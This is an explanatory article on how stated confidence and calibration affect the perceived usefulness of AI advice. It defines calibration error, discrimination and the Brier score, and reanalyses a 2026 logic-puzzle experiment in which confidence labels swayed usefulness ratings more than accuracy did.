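# How confidence and calibration affect the perceived usefulness of AI advice

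## What confidence, calibration and usefulness mean

AI systems that give advice often show how confident they are through a percentage, a label such as "high confidence", or the phrasing of the answer. Researchers and companies collect ratings of how useful people found the advice. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a cough medicine is safe to take with their daily blood-pressure tablets. The system answers yes, with the label "highly confident". With no pharmacist to ask, they take the medicine, and then rate the usefulness of the answer from 1 to 4. Their rating can reflect the wording, the label and what they already believed, but not whether the answer was right, because they do not know.

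Everyday speech runs together several properties of such advice. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. The *confidence level* is how sure the AI says it is about one piece of advice. *Calibration* is the agreement, over many pieces of advice, between stated confidence and the share that proves right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard example: out of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Their formal definition of perfect calibration asks for this at every level at once:

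P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

An adviser is *overconfident* if its stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right, and *underconfident* if its confidence is lower. In an example from *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), it rains on only 70% of the days for which a model forecasts a 90% chance of rain, so the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

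*Discrimination* is how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity and forecasters often call it resolution. It is easy to confuse with calibration, but an adviser can have either without the other.

### Three advisers who are equally accurate

Suppose three AI advisers each answer 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. They differ only in the confidence they attach.

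| Adviser | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration error (ECE) | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-70 | 70% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90-or-50 | 90% on 50 questions, 50% on the other 50 | 45 of 50, and 25 of 50 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Always-95 | 95% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual way to put calibration into one number. The recipe in Guo and colleagues' paper starts by sorting the answers into bins of equal width by stated confidence, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. Within each bin one takes the gap between the average stated confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring the sign. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

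ECE = Σ [n(b) / n] × | acc(b) − conf(b) |

Here n is the total number of answers, n(b) the number in bin b, acc(b) the share of those that are right and conf(b) their average stated confidence. For the three advisers the sums are short:

- Always-70: 100/100 × |0.70 − 0.70| = 0
- 90-or-50: 50/100 × |0.90 − 0.90| + 50/100 × |0.50 − 0.50| = 0
- Always-95: 100/100 × |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25

The formula ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so an adviser that always stated 45% confidence and was right 70% of the time would also score 0.25, even though it is underconfident.

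Always-70 and 90-or-50 are both perfectly calibrated, but 90-or-50 is far more useful. Of its 30 wrong answers, 25 are marked 50%, so a user with time to check only half the answers knows which half to check. That knowledge has what decision theorists call value of information, the expected gain in a decision from learning something before making it. Always-70 marks every answer 70%, so its ratings don't help the user find its 30 errors.

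The last column of the table measures this difference with the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. For 90-or-50, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 50% in 54 of 100 such pairs, and the two tie in about 40 more, which gives an AUC of 0.74. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, show a similar AUC of 0.778 for the older model GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident on those questions, so it had fair discrimination but poor calibration.

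Servajean and Servajean (2026) describe an extreme version in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. Their imaginary adviser states 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect, but if 70 of its 100 answers are right, its ECE is about 0.30, worse than that of Always-95. A reader who knew that 99% meant a wrong answer could pick out every error, while a reader who took the numbers at face value would believe every answer. Servajean and Servajean's general point is that poor calibration leads the user to misread a confidence score, while zero discrimination leaves the score with no information.

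Li and Steyvers observe that developers can often fix poor calibration by rescaling the confidence numbers, but improving discrimination usually requires changes to the model or its training. In the table, relabelling every 95% from Always-95 as 70% would remove its calibration error, but no relabelling could distinguish between answers that all had the same number. When Nizri and colleagues rescaled a rain-forecasting network, its ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.008, while its accuracy barely changed, from 79.5% to 79.7%.

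Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found limits to rescaling in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They recalibrated the confidence of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and used it to decide which questions to hand over to people. The model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers. The combined human and AI answers were 69.3% accurate, against 68.9% for the model alone. Poor discrimination only partly explains the small gain, since people were right where the model was wrong on just 8.9% of the questions.

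The AUCs of the three advisers in the table are comparable because the advisers are equally accurate. Between real systems, a higher AUC may reflect only greater skill at the task, because an adviser who is better at the task also has more information for judging its own answers. Servajean and Servajean therefore recommend a ratio from psychology that divides out task skill. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three simple either-or tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and found ratios between 0.5 and 1 in every case.

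### One answer against a long record

The person with the cough medicine could see how confident the answer was, but nobody could judge the adviser's calibration from that answer alone. Measuring calibration takes a record of many answers and which ones proved right. One wrong answer at 90% confidence doesn't prove that an adviser is miscalibrated, because a calibrated adviser gets one in ten such answers wrong. A short record is also weak evidence, since a calibrated adviser who gives ten answers at 90% confidence still has about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right.

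Even with a long record, measuring calibration takes some judgement. Whoever computes ECE has to choose the bins, a weakness that *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) singles out, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose an adviser states 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 25 right, and states 50% on another 50 and gets 45 right. It is more accurate when it is less confident. Ten bins give an ECE of 0.40, but one wide bin gives 0 because average confidence and accuracy are both 70%.

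Experimenters who want to vary calibration from one answer to the next need a substitute for it. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 experiment with logic puzzles, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues counted advice as calibrated when it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. This is more exactly called *item-level match*, and it is arguably closer to discrimination than to calibration. If a perfectly calibrated adviser states 90% confidence in each of ten answers, the one wrong answer counts as a mismatch.

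To check whether the label "highly confident" is calibrated, researchers must first decide what percentage of the answers given that label should be right, and they do not agree on this. Fregosi and colleagues point out that Bussone and colleagues (2015) treated 75% as high confidence, while Zhang and colleagues (2020) treated it as medium.

### The usual experiment

To study how people use this kind of advice, researchers mostly borrow the *judge-advisor design* from older work on advice between people. The "judge" is the person who makes the decision, and the "advisor" is the AI. The judge answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and may then revise the answer.

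Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a typical version with 348 people from an online work platform. In one of the tasks, participants read seven facts about a person from old US census data, such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. They guessed whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's guess with a short explanation (some participants saw several AIs in turn). To check that they had read the explanation, the study had them select the facts it relied on before guessing and rating their confidence again. The AI advisers were right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases, or 70%. People working alone get 60–70% on such tasks, so blindly copying the AI would have improved their accuracy little.

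Studies of stated confidence add a label or a percentage to the advice, and many ask for a rating at the end.

Asking participants for their own answer before they see the AI's advice helps show whether the advice changed their minds. Without that first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone whose final answer agrees with the AI followed it or thought so all along. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI at the right moments. Twenty used this answer-first order and four showed the advice from the start, so some did both. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices. The answer-first order is also less realistic, because few people write down their own answer before they open a chatbot, and someone who has just committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. In the experiment by Nizri and colleagues,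 by contrast, participants saw the rain forecast from the start and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity.

### Rating, trust, reliance and benefit

Such an experiment can measure four things, all of which appear in the cough-medicine case. *Perceived utility* is the user's own rating of how useful the advice was, which is the number on the form. *Trust* is the user's willingness to bring the next question to the same system. *Reliance* is acting on the advice, in this case by taking the medicine. *Realised benefit* is whether the user ended up better off than they would have been without the advice, which here depends on how the two drugs interact.

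Trust is an attitude. Lee and See, whose 2004 definition Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, adopt, describe it as the attitude that a system will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. Perceived utility is just as subjective, though it usually concerns a piece of advice the user has in front of them, where trust concerns the system and what it will do next. (The phrase "trust calibration", common in this literature, refers to how well a user's trust fits a system's real performance. It is a property of the user, and a separate matter from whether the AI's percentages are honest.)

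Reliance is behaviour: following the advice, adjusting towards it or ignoring it. For numerical estimates the common measure is the *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the recommendation that the person actually moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their first estimate toward a recommendation, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it outright. Someone who first forecasts 100 sales, sees a recommendation of 200 and settles on 138 has a weight of advice of 0.38. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports that same average for people who saw only the recommendation of a company's own AI.

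For yes-or-no decisions, researchers count how often people follow wrong advice (*automation bias*) and how often they reject right advice (*conservatism bias*). Reviews such as Raees and Papangelis's use the terms over-reliance and under-reliance. A high overall rate of agreement with the AI doesn't show which bias is present, if either, because it combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

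Studies have often used the word "trust" for different things. Scharowski and colleagues contrast two experiments that both claimed to measure it. Lai and Tan counted how often people accepted a machine's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine, while Cheng and colleagues gave people a questionnaire about an algorithm for university admissions. Lai and Tan were measuring reliance. The distinction matters because one measure can change without the other. In the experiments by Nizri and colleagues, one way of adjusting the displayed probabilities brought people's decisions closer to the forecasts, but their trust ratings showed no apparent difference.

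Measuring realised benefit requires known outcomes and a baseline. In the answer-first design, the natural baseline is the person's own accuracy before seeing the advice. A person who goes from 10 right answers out of 20 to 13 has gained 15 percentage points, however useful they rated the advice. But the same gain can look much smaller when compared with the accuracy of the AI alone. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two likeliest answers on questions where its confidence was low. These people got 38.3% right, compared with 28.4% for people working without help and 37.7% for the model alone. Most of the improvement came on questions where the model's suggestions were correct, with a gain of 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

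## An experiment that compared confidence level with calibration

Fregosi and three colleagues at the University of Milano-Bicocca measured perceived utility, reliance and realised benefit in a single experiment, which lets us check whether the three rise and fall together. Their paper appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. They gave 184 adults, with an average age of 29, the same 20 logic puzzles in the same order.

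The puzzles came from a book of intelligence tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck and from Youmath, an Italian mathematics website. Each had five possible answers, so blind guessing would get 20% right. In a pilot study, people working alone managed about 26%. For every puzzle, a participant went through four steps:

1. They chose an answer and rated their own confidence in it from 1 to 4.
2. They saw the puzzle again with the AI's answer and one of three Italian phrases, meaning that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident.
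3. They kept or changed their answer and rated their confidence again.
4. They rated how useful the AI's support had been on that puzzle, from 1 ("Not at all useful") to 4 ("Extremely useful").

The published procedure includes no step at which participants learned the correct answer.

The researchers scripted all 20 answers and confidence labels in advance instead of using a real AI, and they made ten of the answers right. The label matched the answer on eight puzzles (high confidence when right, or low when wrong) and did not match on seven. The other five had a medium label, which the researchers added to make the system more believable. They call the eight puzzles "calibrated" and the seven "miscalibrated", but "matched" and "mismatched" are clearer names for whether a label fits an individual answer.

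### Ratings followed the label

The paper's main results are averages for each kind of advice:

| Advice | Usefulness rating (1–4) | Appropriate reliance | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 2.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium confidence | 2.24 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low confidence | 1.87 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 5.96 |
| Matched ("calibrated") | 2.21 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
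| Mismatched ("miscalibrated") | 2.09 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 6.29 |

On a scale from 1 to 4, participants rated high-confidence advice 0.61 points above low-confidence advice, and matched advice 0.12 points above mismatched advice. The first difference was about five times as large as the second. Participants were not very impressed with any of the advice, since even high-confidence advice averaged slightly below the midpoint of 2.5.

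Fregosi and colleagues compared the ratings with a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the ratings from two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Both differences were statistically significant, with p < 0.001 for high versus low confidence and p = 0.002 for matched versus mismatched. They call both effects small, but give an effect size only for the confidence label (0.3).

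They conclude from the ratings that the AI's apparent certainty may influence users more than its actual reliability does. They also conclude that participants could sense, "at some level", whether the AI's confidence fitted its answers, even though nobody had told them. They suggest that people feel a kind of discomfort when an AI is sure of a wrong answer or hesitant about a right one, and that this lowers the rating. The evidence that the label influenced participants still holds after a closer look at the design, but the evidence that they sensed calibration is much weaker.

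### Match mattered more for accuracy than for ratings

Between their first and final answers, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on matched puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) but by only 2 points on mismatched puzzles (0 to 4). Whether the label fitted the answer therefore had a large effect on how much the advice helped, but it changed the usefulness rating by only 0.12.

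The paper's measure of *appropriate reliance* points the same way, at 0.47 for matched advice against 0.25 for mismatched advice (Z = 11.96). It is the share of cases that fit one of four patterns:

- the AI was wrong and the person's final answer was right
- the AI was right and the person corrected a wrong first answer
- the AI and both of the person's answers were right, and the person became more confident
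- the AI and both of the person's answers were wrong, and the person became less confident

A score of 0.47 therefore doesn't mean that people ended up right 47% of the time. Someone who kept a wrong answer but became less confident in it counts as relying appropriately. Someone who was right and "totally confident" from the start, and then received correct advice, does not count, because their confidence could not rise any further.

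For the two biases the paper uses odds ratios. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, spell out the formula:

bias = [h / (N − h)] ÷ [g / (N − g)]

Here N is the number of answers in a condition. For automation bias, h is the number of cases in which people abandoned a right answer after wrong advice, and g is the number in which they kept it. For conservatism bias, h is the number of cases in which people stayed wrong despite right advice, and g is the number in which they corrected themselves. A value of 1 means that the harmful and helpful responses were equally common. In Campagner and colleagues' studies of clinicians, conservatism bias (which they call self-anchoring) reached 6.94 among people reading MRI scans, so the values of around 6 in the puzzle experiment are not implausibly high.

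Some numbers in the table occur twice because they describe the same answers. Automation bias is 0.14 for both low-confidence and matched advice, and 0.46 for both high-confidence and mismatched advice. Automation bias concerns only wrong advice, and wrong advice is "matched" when its confidence is low. The same goes for conservatism bias, where matched right advice is right advice with high confidence, and only the N in the formula differs.

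Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people given mismatched advice stuck to their first answers partly because they noticed something wrong with the system. But all the correct advice in that group was labeled low-confidence, so people could have ignored it because they believed the label, without noticing that it was wrong.

### How accurate was the advice behind each label?

If high-confidence advice had been right much more often than low-confidence advice, participants might have rated it higher simply because it was better. The paper doesn't report how many answers were right and wrong for each confidence label, but these counts can be calculated from the published averages.

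Fifteen puzzles had either a high or a low label, and the same fifteen were either matched or mismatched. Their ratings must therefore add up to the same total however one sorts them:

- sorted by match: 8 × 2.21 + 7 × 2.09 = 32.31
- sorted by label, with 7 high and 8 low: 7 × 2.48 + 8 × 1.87 = 32.32

With 8 high-confidence and 7 low-confidence puzzles, the second total would be 32.93, and with 6 high and 9 low it would be 31.71. Rounding cannot explain differences that large. The test results also support 7 high and 8 low. The paper reports Z = 11.93 for appropriate reliance under high versus low confidence, and the standard formula gives that value with those numbers but gives 11.84 with 8 high and 7 low.

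If r of the high-confidence answers were right, then 8 − r of the low-confidence answers were wrong, because these two kinds of answer make up the eight matched puzzles. Eight answers had the low label in total, so the other r were right. The high and low groups therefore contained the same number of right answers.

That number, r, was most likely four. Ten answers were right overall, which leaves 10 − 2r right answers for the five medium puzzles, so r can only be 3, 4 or 5. If r were 5, no medium advice would have been right, and the paper could not have reported a conservatism bias for right medium advice. The choice between 3 and 4 depends on the two conservatism figures for right advice with low confidence, which are 6.29 when N is 1,288 (seven puzzles times 184 people) and 5.96 when N is 1,472 (eight puzzles). Both figures fit only if people stayed wrong about 445 times and corrected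 themselves about 100 times, so about 545 first answers were wrong. If these came from four puzzles, with 736 answers, 26% of first answers were right, the same as in the pilot. If they came from three puzzles, with 552 answers, only about 1% were right, far below what guessing achieves.

| Label | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 40% |
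| Low | 4 | 4 | 50% |

These counts are an inference from rounded figures. Fregosi and colleagues name a public dataset in their paper, which would settle the matter directly.

If the counts are right, the labels carried almost no information about whether the advice was right, with an AUC of 0.53, barely above chance. Participants still rated advice with the high label 0.61 points above advice with the low label. Accuracy can explain very little of that gap, because even if people had rated right advice a full point above wrong advice, a 7-percentage-point difference in accuracy would produce a gap of only 0.07 points. The medium label is perhaps even stronger evidence, since medium-confidence advice was right less often than low-confidence advice but was rated 0.37 points higher.

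### Did high-confidence advice help more?

There is another innocent explanation for the high ratings. An answer can only help someone who uses it, and people may have used the high-confidence advice more. The odds ratios and their confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of how often each kind of advice changed an answer for better or worse:

| Advice | Answers given | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
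|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 736 | about 340 | |
| Right, low confidence | 736 | about 100 | |
| Wrong, high confidence | 552 | | about 70 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 736 | | about 25 |

These estimates are close to the published accuracy gains, although they leave out a few rarer patterns, such as people who abandoned a right answer even though the AI agreed with it. For matched advice, 340 corrections minus 25 losses, divided by 1,472 answers, gives a gain of 21 percentage points, compared with the published 20. For mismatched advice, 100 corrections minus 70 losses, divided by 1,288 answers, gives 2 points, the same as the published gain.

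On these puzzles, low confidence in right answers did more damage than high confidence in wrong ones, the danger that the title *Too Sure for Our Own Good* refers to. The first kept people from making about 240 corrections, while the second led them to abandon perhaps 45 more right answers. The main reason is that the puzzles were hard. Most people started with a wrong answer, so few had a right one to abandon. On an easier task, where most people start out right, high confidence in wrong answers could easily do more damage.

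By the same estimates, high-confidence advice raised accuracy by about 21 points and low-confidence advice by about 5. So participants had some reason to find the high-confidence advice more useful. They followed it more often, and following it usually helped because the AI was right more often than they were. Fregosi and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which exaggerated confidence improved users' accuracy, and the mechanism may have been similar here.

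But this cannot fully explain the ratings. The improvement in accuracy differed by about 16 points between high- and low-confidence advice, and by 18 points between matched and mismatched advice. If participants had rated the advice by how much it helped them, the two gaps in the ratings should have been about equal. Instead, the gap was 0.61 for confidence and 0.12 for matching.

Appropriate reliance was also higher under high confidence, at 0.49 compared with 0.27 under low confidence. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that clear signals help people work out what the AI "thinks" and so tell its good advice from its bad. The estimated counts support a simpler explanation, that the improvement came mostly from people following right advice more often. Corrected answers make up about 0.26 of the score under high confidence and 0.07 under low confidence, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.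 People were also more likely to follow wrong advice when confidence was high.

### Did people sense calibration?

The 0.12 gap between matched and mismatched advice is the paper's evidence that participants noticed whether confidence fitted correctness. To see what such a gap measures, suppose that there were equally many puzzles of all four kinds. The gap would then be:

matched − mismatched = ½ × [(right − wrong, at high confidence) − (right − wrong, at low confidence)]

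Statisticians call this an interaction. It measures how much more people prefer right advice to wrong advice when the label is high than when it is low. If correctness raised the rating by the same amount under both labels, the interaction would be zero, however well people spotted right answers.

Matched advice can be rated higher than mismatched advice even if people never compare the stated confidence with the advice's accuracy. In an invented example, people rate confident advice 2.7 when it is right and 2.3 when it is wrong, and rate all low-confidence advice 1.9 because they barely look at it. Matched advice (confident and right, or low-confidence and wrong) then averages 2.3 and mismatched advice 2.1, a gap of 0.2.

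Logic puzzles make this quite likely, because their solutions are often hard to find and easy to check. *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment with puzzles from the same website. In one puzzle, the solver has to discard one pair of numbers from 11:22, 01:11, 15:51, 16:61 and 22:54. The answer is presumably 16:61, the only pair that cannot be a time on a digital clock. If a highly confident AI proposes 16:61, someone who had missed the pattern may see it at once and will probably find the advice very useful. If the AI is only slightly confident, the same person may not check the answer, and would then rate it no higher than a wrong one.

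The estimated counts fit this account. People who started out wrong corrected themselves about 62% of the time when correct advice came with high confidence, but only 18% of the time when it came with low confidence.

A more direct test is whether people marked the AI down for being sure and wrong, as the discomfort explanation predicts. The paper doesn't report average ratings for right and wrong advice separately, but the inferred counts set limits on what they can have been. Matched advice and low-confidence advice contain the same four wrong answers. They differ only in their four right answers, which have high confidence in one group and low confidence in the other. From the two totals it follows that right advice got about 0.68 points more with the high label:

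(8 × 2.21 − 8 × 1.87) ÷ 4 = 0.68

For wrong advice the totals give only a range, but advice with the high-confidence label came out ahead across that whole range. Its advantage was about 0.2 points in the most extreme case, where every participant gave every wrong low-confidence answer the minimum rating of 1, and about 0.5 points if right and wrong advice got similar ratings under the low-confidence label. So participants apparently rated wrong answers as more useful when the AI expressed high confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that misplaced confidence bothered them, although the labels were on different puzzles, which may explain some of the advantage.

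The gap of 0.12 also depends on how many high-confidence answers each group contained. In the inferred design, four of the eight matched puzzles had the high label, but only three of the seven mismatched ones did. If participants had rated answers by the label alone, giving 2.48 to every high-confidence answer and 1.87 to every low-confidence one, matched advice would still have scored 0.04 higher. If each group had contained three right answers instead of four, matched advice would have scored 0.12 lower by the same calculation. An imbalance of one puzzle can therefore create or hide a gap of this size.

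Although none of this proves that people cannot sense poor calibration, other evidence suggests that most do not. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which only 26% of participants recognised that an overconfident AI was overconfident, and 29% recognised underconfidence.

The conclusion that certainty outweighs "actual reliability" needs a similar qualification, because the experiment never compared a reliable adviser with an unreliable one. All 184 participants saw the same adviser, which got 10 of 20 answers right. The experiment varied how well the confidence label fitted individual answers. People who used both a calibrated and an uncalibrated system for some time might well come to prefer the calibrated one, particularly if they found out which answers were right.

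### Order, repeated ratings and stakes

Every participant saw the puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always came with the same advice and the same label. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that learning or differences in difficulty may have affected the results. They recommend random ordering in future studies.

The order was also not entirely random. To keep people from losing faith in the system early, the researchers made sure that none of the first three answers was wrong or mismatched, so all three must have been right answers with high or medium confidence. By the inferred counts, the whole experiment had only six of those, four high and two medium, so between one and three of the four right high-confidence answers were among the first three. Natali and colleagues went further and began with nine right answers in a row, because early experience shapes trust.

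Suppose participants rated the first three answers 0.3 points higher than they would have later, because the task was new and the AI had not yet made a mistake. If all three answers had high confidence, this would raise the average rating for matched advice by 0.11 points, which is nearly the whole gap between matched and mismatched advice. It would raise the average for high-confidence advice by 0.13 points, so most of the 0.61-point gap between high- and low-confidence advice would remain.

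Quirks of individual puzzles raise the same concern. If one matched puzzle drew ratings one point higher than usual, the average of its group of eight would rise by 0.125. Four of the seven high-confidence puzzles would have to be that unusual to produce the gap between high and low confidence.

The Mann-Whitney test treats the ratings as separate observations, 1,472 for matched advice and 1,288 for mismatched advice, but they came from the same 184 people judging the same 15 puzzles. Having the same people rate both kinds of advice is not necessarily a problem. Someone who rates everything generously raises both averages, and a test that compared each person's ratings with one another could even have been more sensitive. The small number of puzzles is more serious. A p-value of 0.002 suggests that the gap would probably appear again with other people and the same puzzles, but it is little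 evidence of whether it would appear with new puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues defend the assumption of independence by noting that the correctness of one person's answers was only weakly related from puzzle to puzzle. They give no such figure for the usefulness ratings, where personal habits probably matter more. An analysis that allowed for differences between both people and puzzles would be a better test, and the dataset should make one possible.

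The experiment measured perceived utility with a single question after every puzzle. This is quicker than asking several questions and lets researchers compare individual pieces of advice, but the meaning of the rating is less clear. Someone who already had the right answer and saw the AI agree might give a 4 for the reassurance or a 1 because the advice changed nothing. A high confidence label could also raise the rating simply because people took the question to be about how helpful the AI *sounded*. Natali and colleagues instead combined several questions about usefulness into a score, and the answers were consistent with one another (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect consistency). However, they asked these questions before and after the whole session, so their score reflects a general opinion of AI support.

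Fregosi and colleagues also note that logic puzzles may not capture decisions in medicine, finance or law. Participants were close to guessing on these puzzles, so they had little to go on besides the label. A doctor with years of experience may give the label less weight. On the other hand, a person can check a proposed solution to a puzzle by thinking it through, which the person with the cough medicine cannot do, so they have even less chance of telling a confident right answer from a confident wrong one when they rate it.

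## What a stated confidence is worth to the person deciding

Participants in the puzzle experiment rated advice higher when the AI sounded sure. This may have been reasonable, because if stated confidence is well calibrated, advice given with 90% confidence is worth more than advice given with 30%. Decision theory lets us calculate how much more.

Take a puzzle with five possible answers that people working alone get right 26% of the time, as in the pilot for that experiment. An AI proposes an answer with confidence c. If the AI is calibrated, someone who adopts its answer is right with probability c, and someone who keeps their own is right with probability 0.26. A user who simply wants to be right takes the better of the two, so the advice adds:

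value = max(c, 0.26) − 0.26

| Stated confidence | Better choice | Chance of being right | Added by the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | adopt the AI's answer | 90% | 64 points |
| 50% | adopt the AI's answer | 50% | 24 points |
| 30% | adopt the AI's answer | 30% | 4 points |
| below 26% | keep one's own answer | 26% | 0 |

The 64 points are a net gain. If the user's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, then over 100 puzzles at 90% confidence, a user who adopts the AI's answers corrects about 67 wrong answers and gives up about 3 right ones. On the rest, both are right or both are wrong.

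The same advice is worth less to someone who knows more. A person who is right 80% of the time gains only 10 percentage points of accuracy from calibrated advice given at 90% confidence, and nothing from advice given at 50%.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of any piece of information as the expected payoff of an ideal user who has it, minus the expected payoff of the same user without it. The ideal user knows how often each signal goes with each outcome and always picks the decision with the highest expected payoff. More information can never lower their expected payoff, because they could ignore it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats such a user's performance as the upper limit for real people with the same advice.

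Guo, Wu and colleagues illustrate the definition with an umbrella. Getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 100, carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50, and the other two outcomes involve no loss. Carrying the umbrella is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above one third. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone without a forecast should leave it at home. A forecast of 10% doesn't change that decision, so it is worth nothing that day. A forecast of 90% does change it, which cuts the expected loss from 90 to 5. Miscalibration does harm only when it changes the decision, so the 90% forecast would still lead to the right choice if the true chance were 70%.

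So a user who assumes the AI is calibrated is right to rate confident advice higher. But the assumption may be wrong, and the user can't test it from a single answer. In the puzzle experiment it was badly wrong, since by the inferred counts, advice labeled high-confidence was correct only 7 percentage points more often than advice labeled low-confidence.

The calculation also assumes that people decide as soon as they have the advice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses when advice makes the final decision worse if people can first gather more information at a cost. Suppose our puzzle-solver could look up the solution, which would make them right 95% of the time but take effort they weigh as equal to 20 points of accuracy. Without advice, looking it up raises their accuracy by 69 points, so they do it. With calibrated advice at 80%, it would add only 15 points, so they don't. Their accuracy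 falls from 95% to 80%, but they save effort worth 20 points, which leaves them 5 points better off. They could fairly rate the advice as useful even though it made their answer less likely to be right.

### When the number changes the decision

The three advisers Always-70, 90-or-50 and Always-95 each get 70 of 100 questions right. How much their advice is worth depends on who receives it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for users who are equally good at all 100 questions:

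| User's accuracy alone | Always-70 | 90-or-50 | Always-95, taken at face value | Always-95, read as 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | +44 | +44 | +44 | +44 |
| 60% | +10 | +15 | +10 | +10 |
| 80% | 0 | +5 | −10 | 0 |

The confidence numbers make no difference to the user who is right 26% of the time, who should adopt every answer because even those at 50% are more likely to be right than their own. The user who is right 60% of the time does better with the 90-or-50 adviser, because they can adopt the answers at 90% and keep their own when the adviser is at 50%. Discrimination improves the user's accuracy when the AI's confidence is sometimes above and sometimes below the user's own accuracy.

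Overconfidence harms only the user at 80%, who abandons their own better answers because they believe the 95%.

### What calibration adds

The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, grades calibration and discrimination together. For each answer, one takes the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong) and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. If one groups the answers by stated confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

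Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

- calibration error = Σ [n(k) / n] × (conf(k) − acc(k))²
- resolution = Σ [n(k) / n] × (acc(k) − acc)²
- base uncertainty = acc × (1 − acc)

Here k is a group of answers with the same stated confidence, n(k) is the number of answers in the group, n is the total number of answers, conf(k) is the group's stated confidence, acc(k) is the share of the group that is right, and acc is the share of all answers that are right. Calibration error is the same as ECE except that it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures discrimination and is large when accuracy varies a lot between the confidence groups. Base uncertainty is 0.21 for any adviser who is right 70% of the time.

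The table adds a fourth adviser, 99-or-80. It gives the same answers as 90-or-50 but states 99% instead of 90%, and 80% instead of 50%.

| Adviser | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-70 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90-or-50 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Always-95 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |
| 99-or-80 | 0.049 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.219 |

99-or-80 has a slightly worse Brier score than an adviser who always states 70%. But a user who knows that its 99% means 90% and its 80% means 50% can remove its calibration error, which lowers the score to 0.17. The correction also improves decisions. A user who is right 60% of the time alone gains 10 percentage points of accuracy by believing 99-or-80 and 15 by correcting it. Reading Always-95's 95% as 70% also removes its calibration error, but its score falls only to 0.21 because its resolution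 is zero.

Resolution can also be read as the value of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the loss from a mistake is the square of its size, a signal's value equals the variance it removes. The correctness of one of these answers has a variance of 0.21, and knowing the answer's confidence group removes 0.04 of that for both 90-or-50 and 99-or-80.

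Calibration alone is a weak reason to rely on an adviser. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who knows the local climate learns nothing from the forecast.
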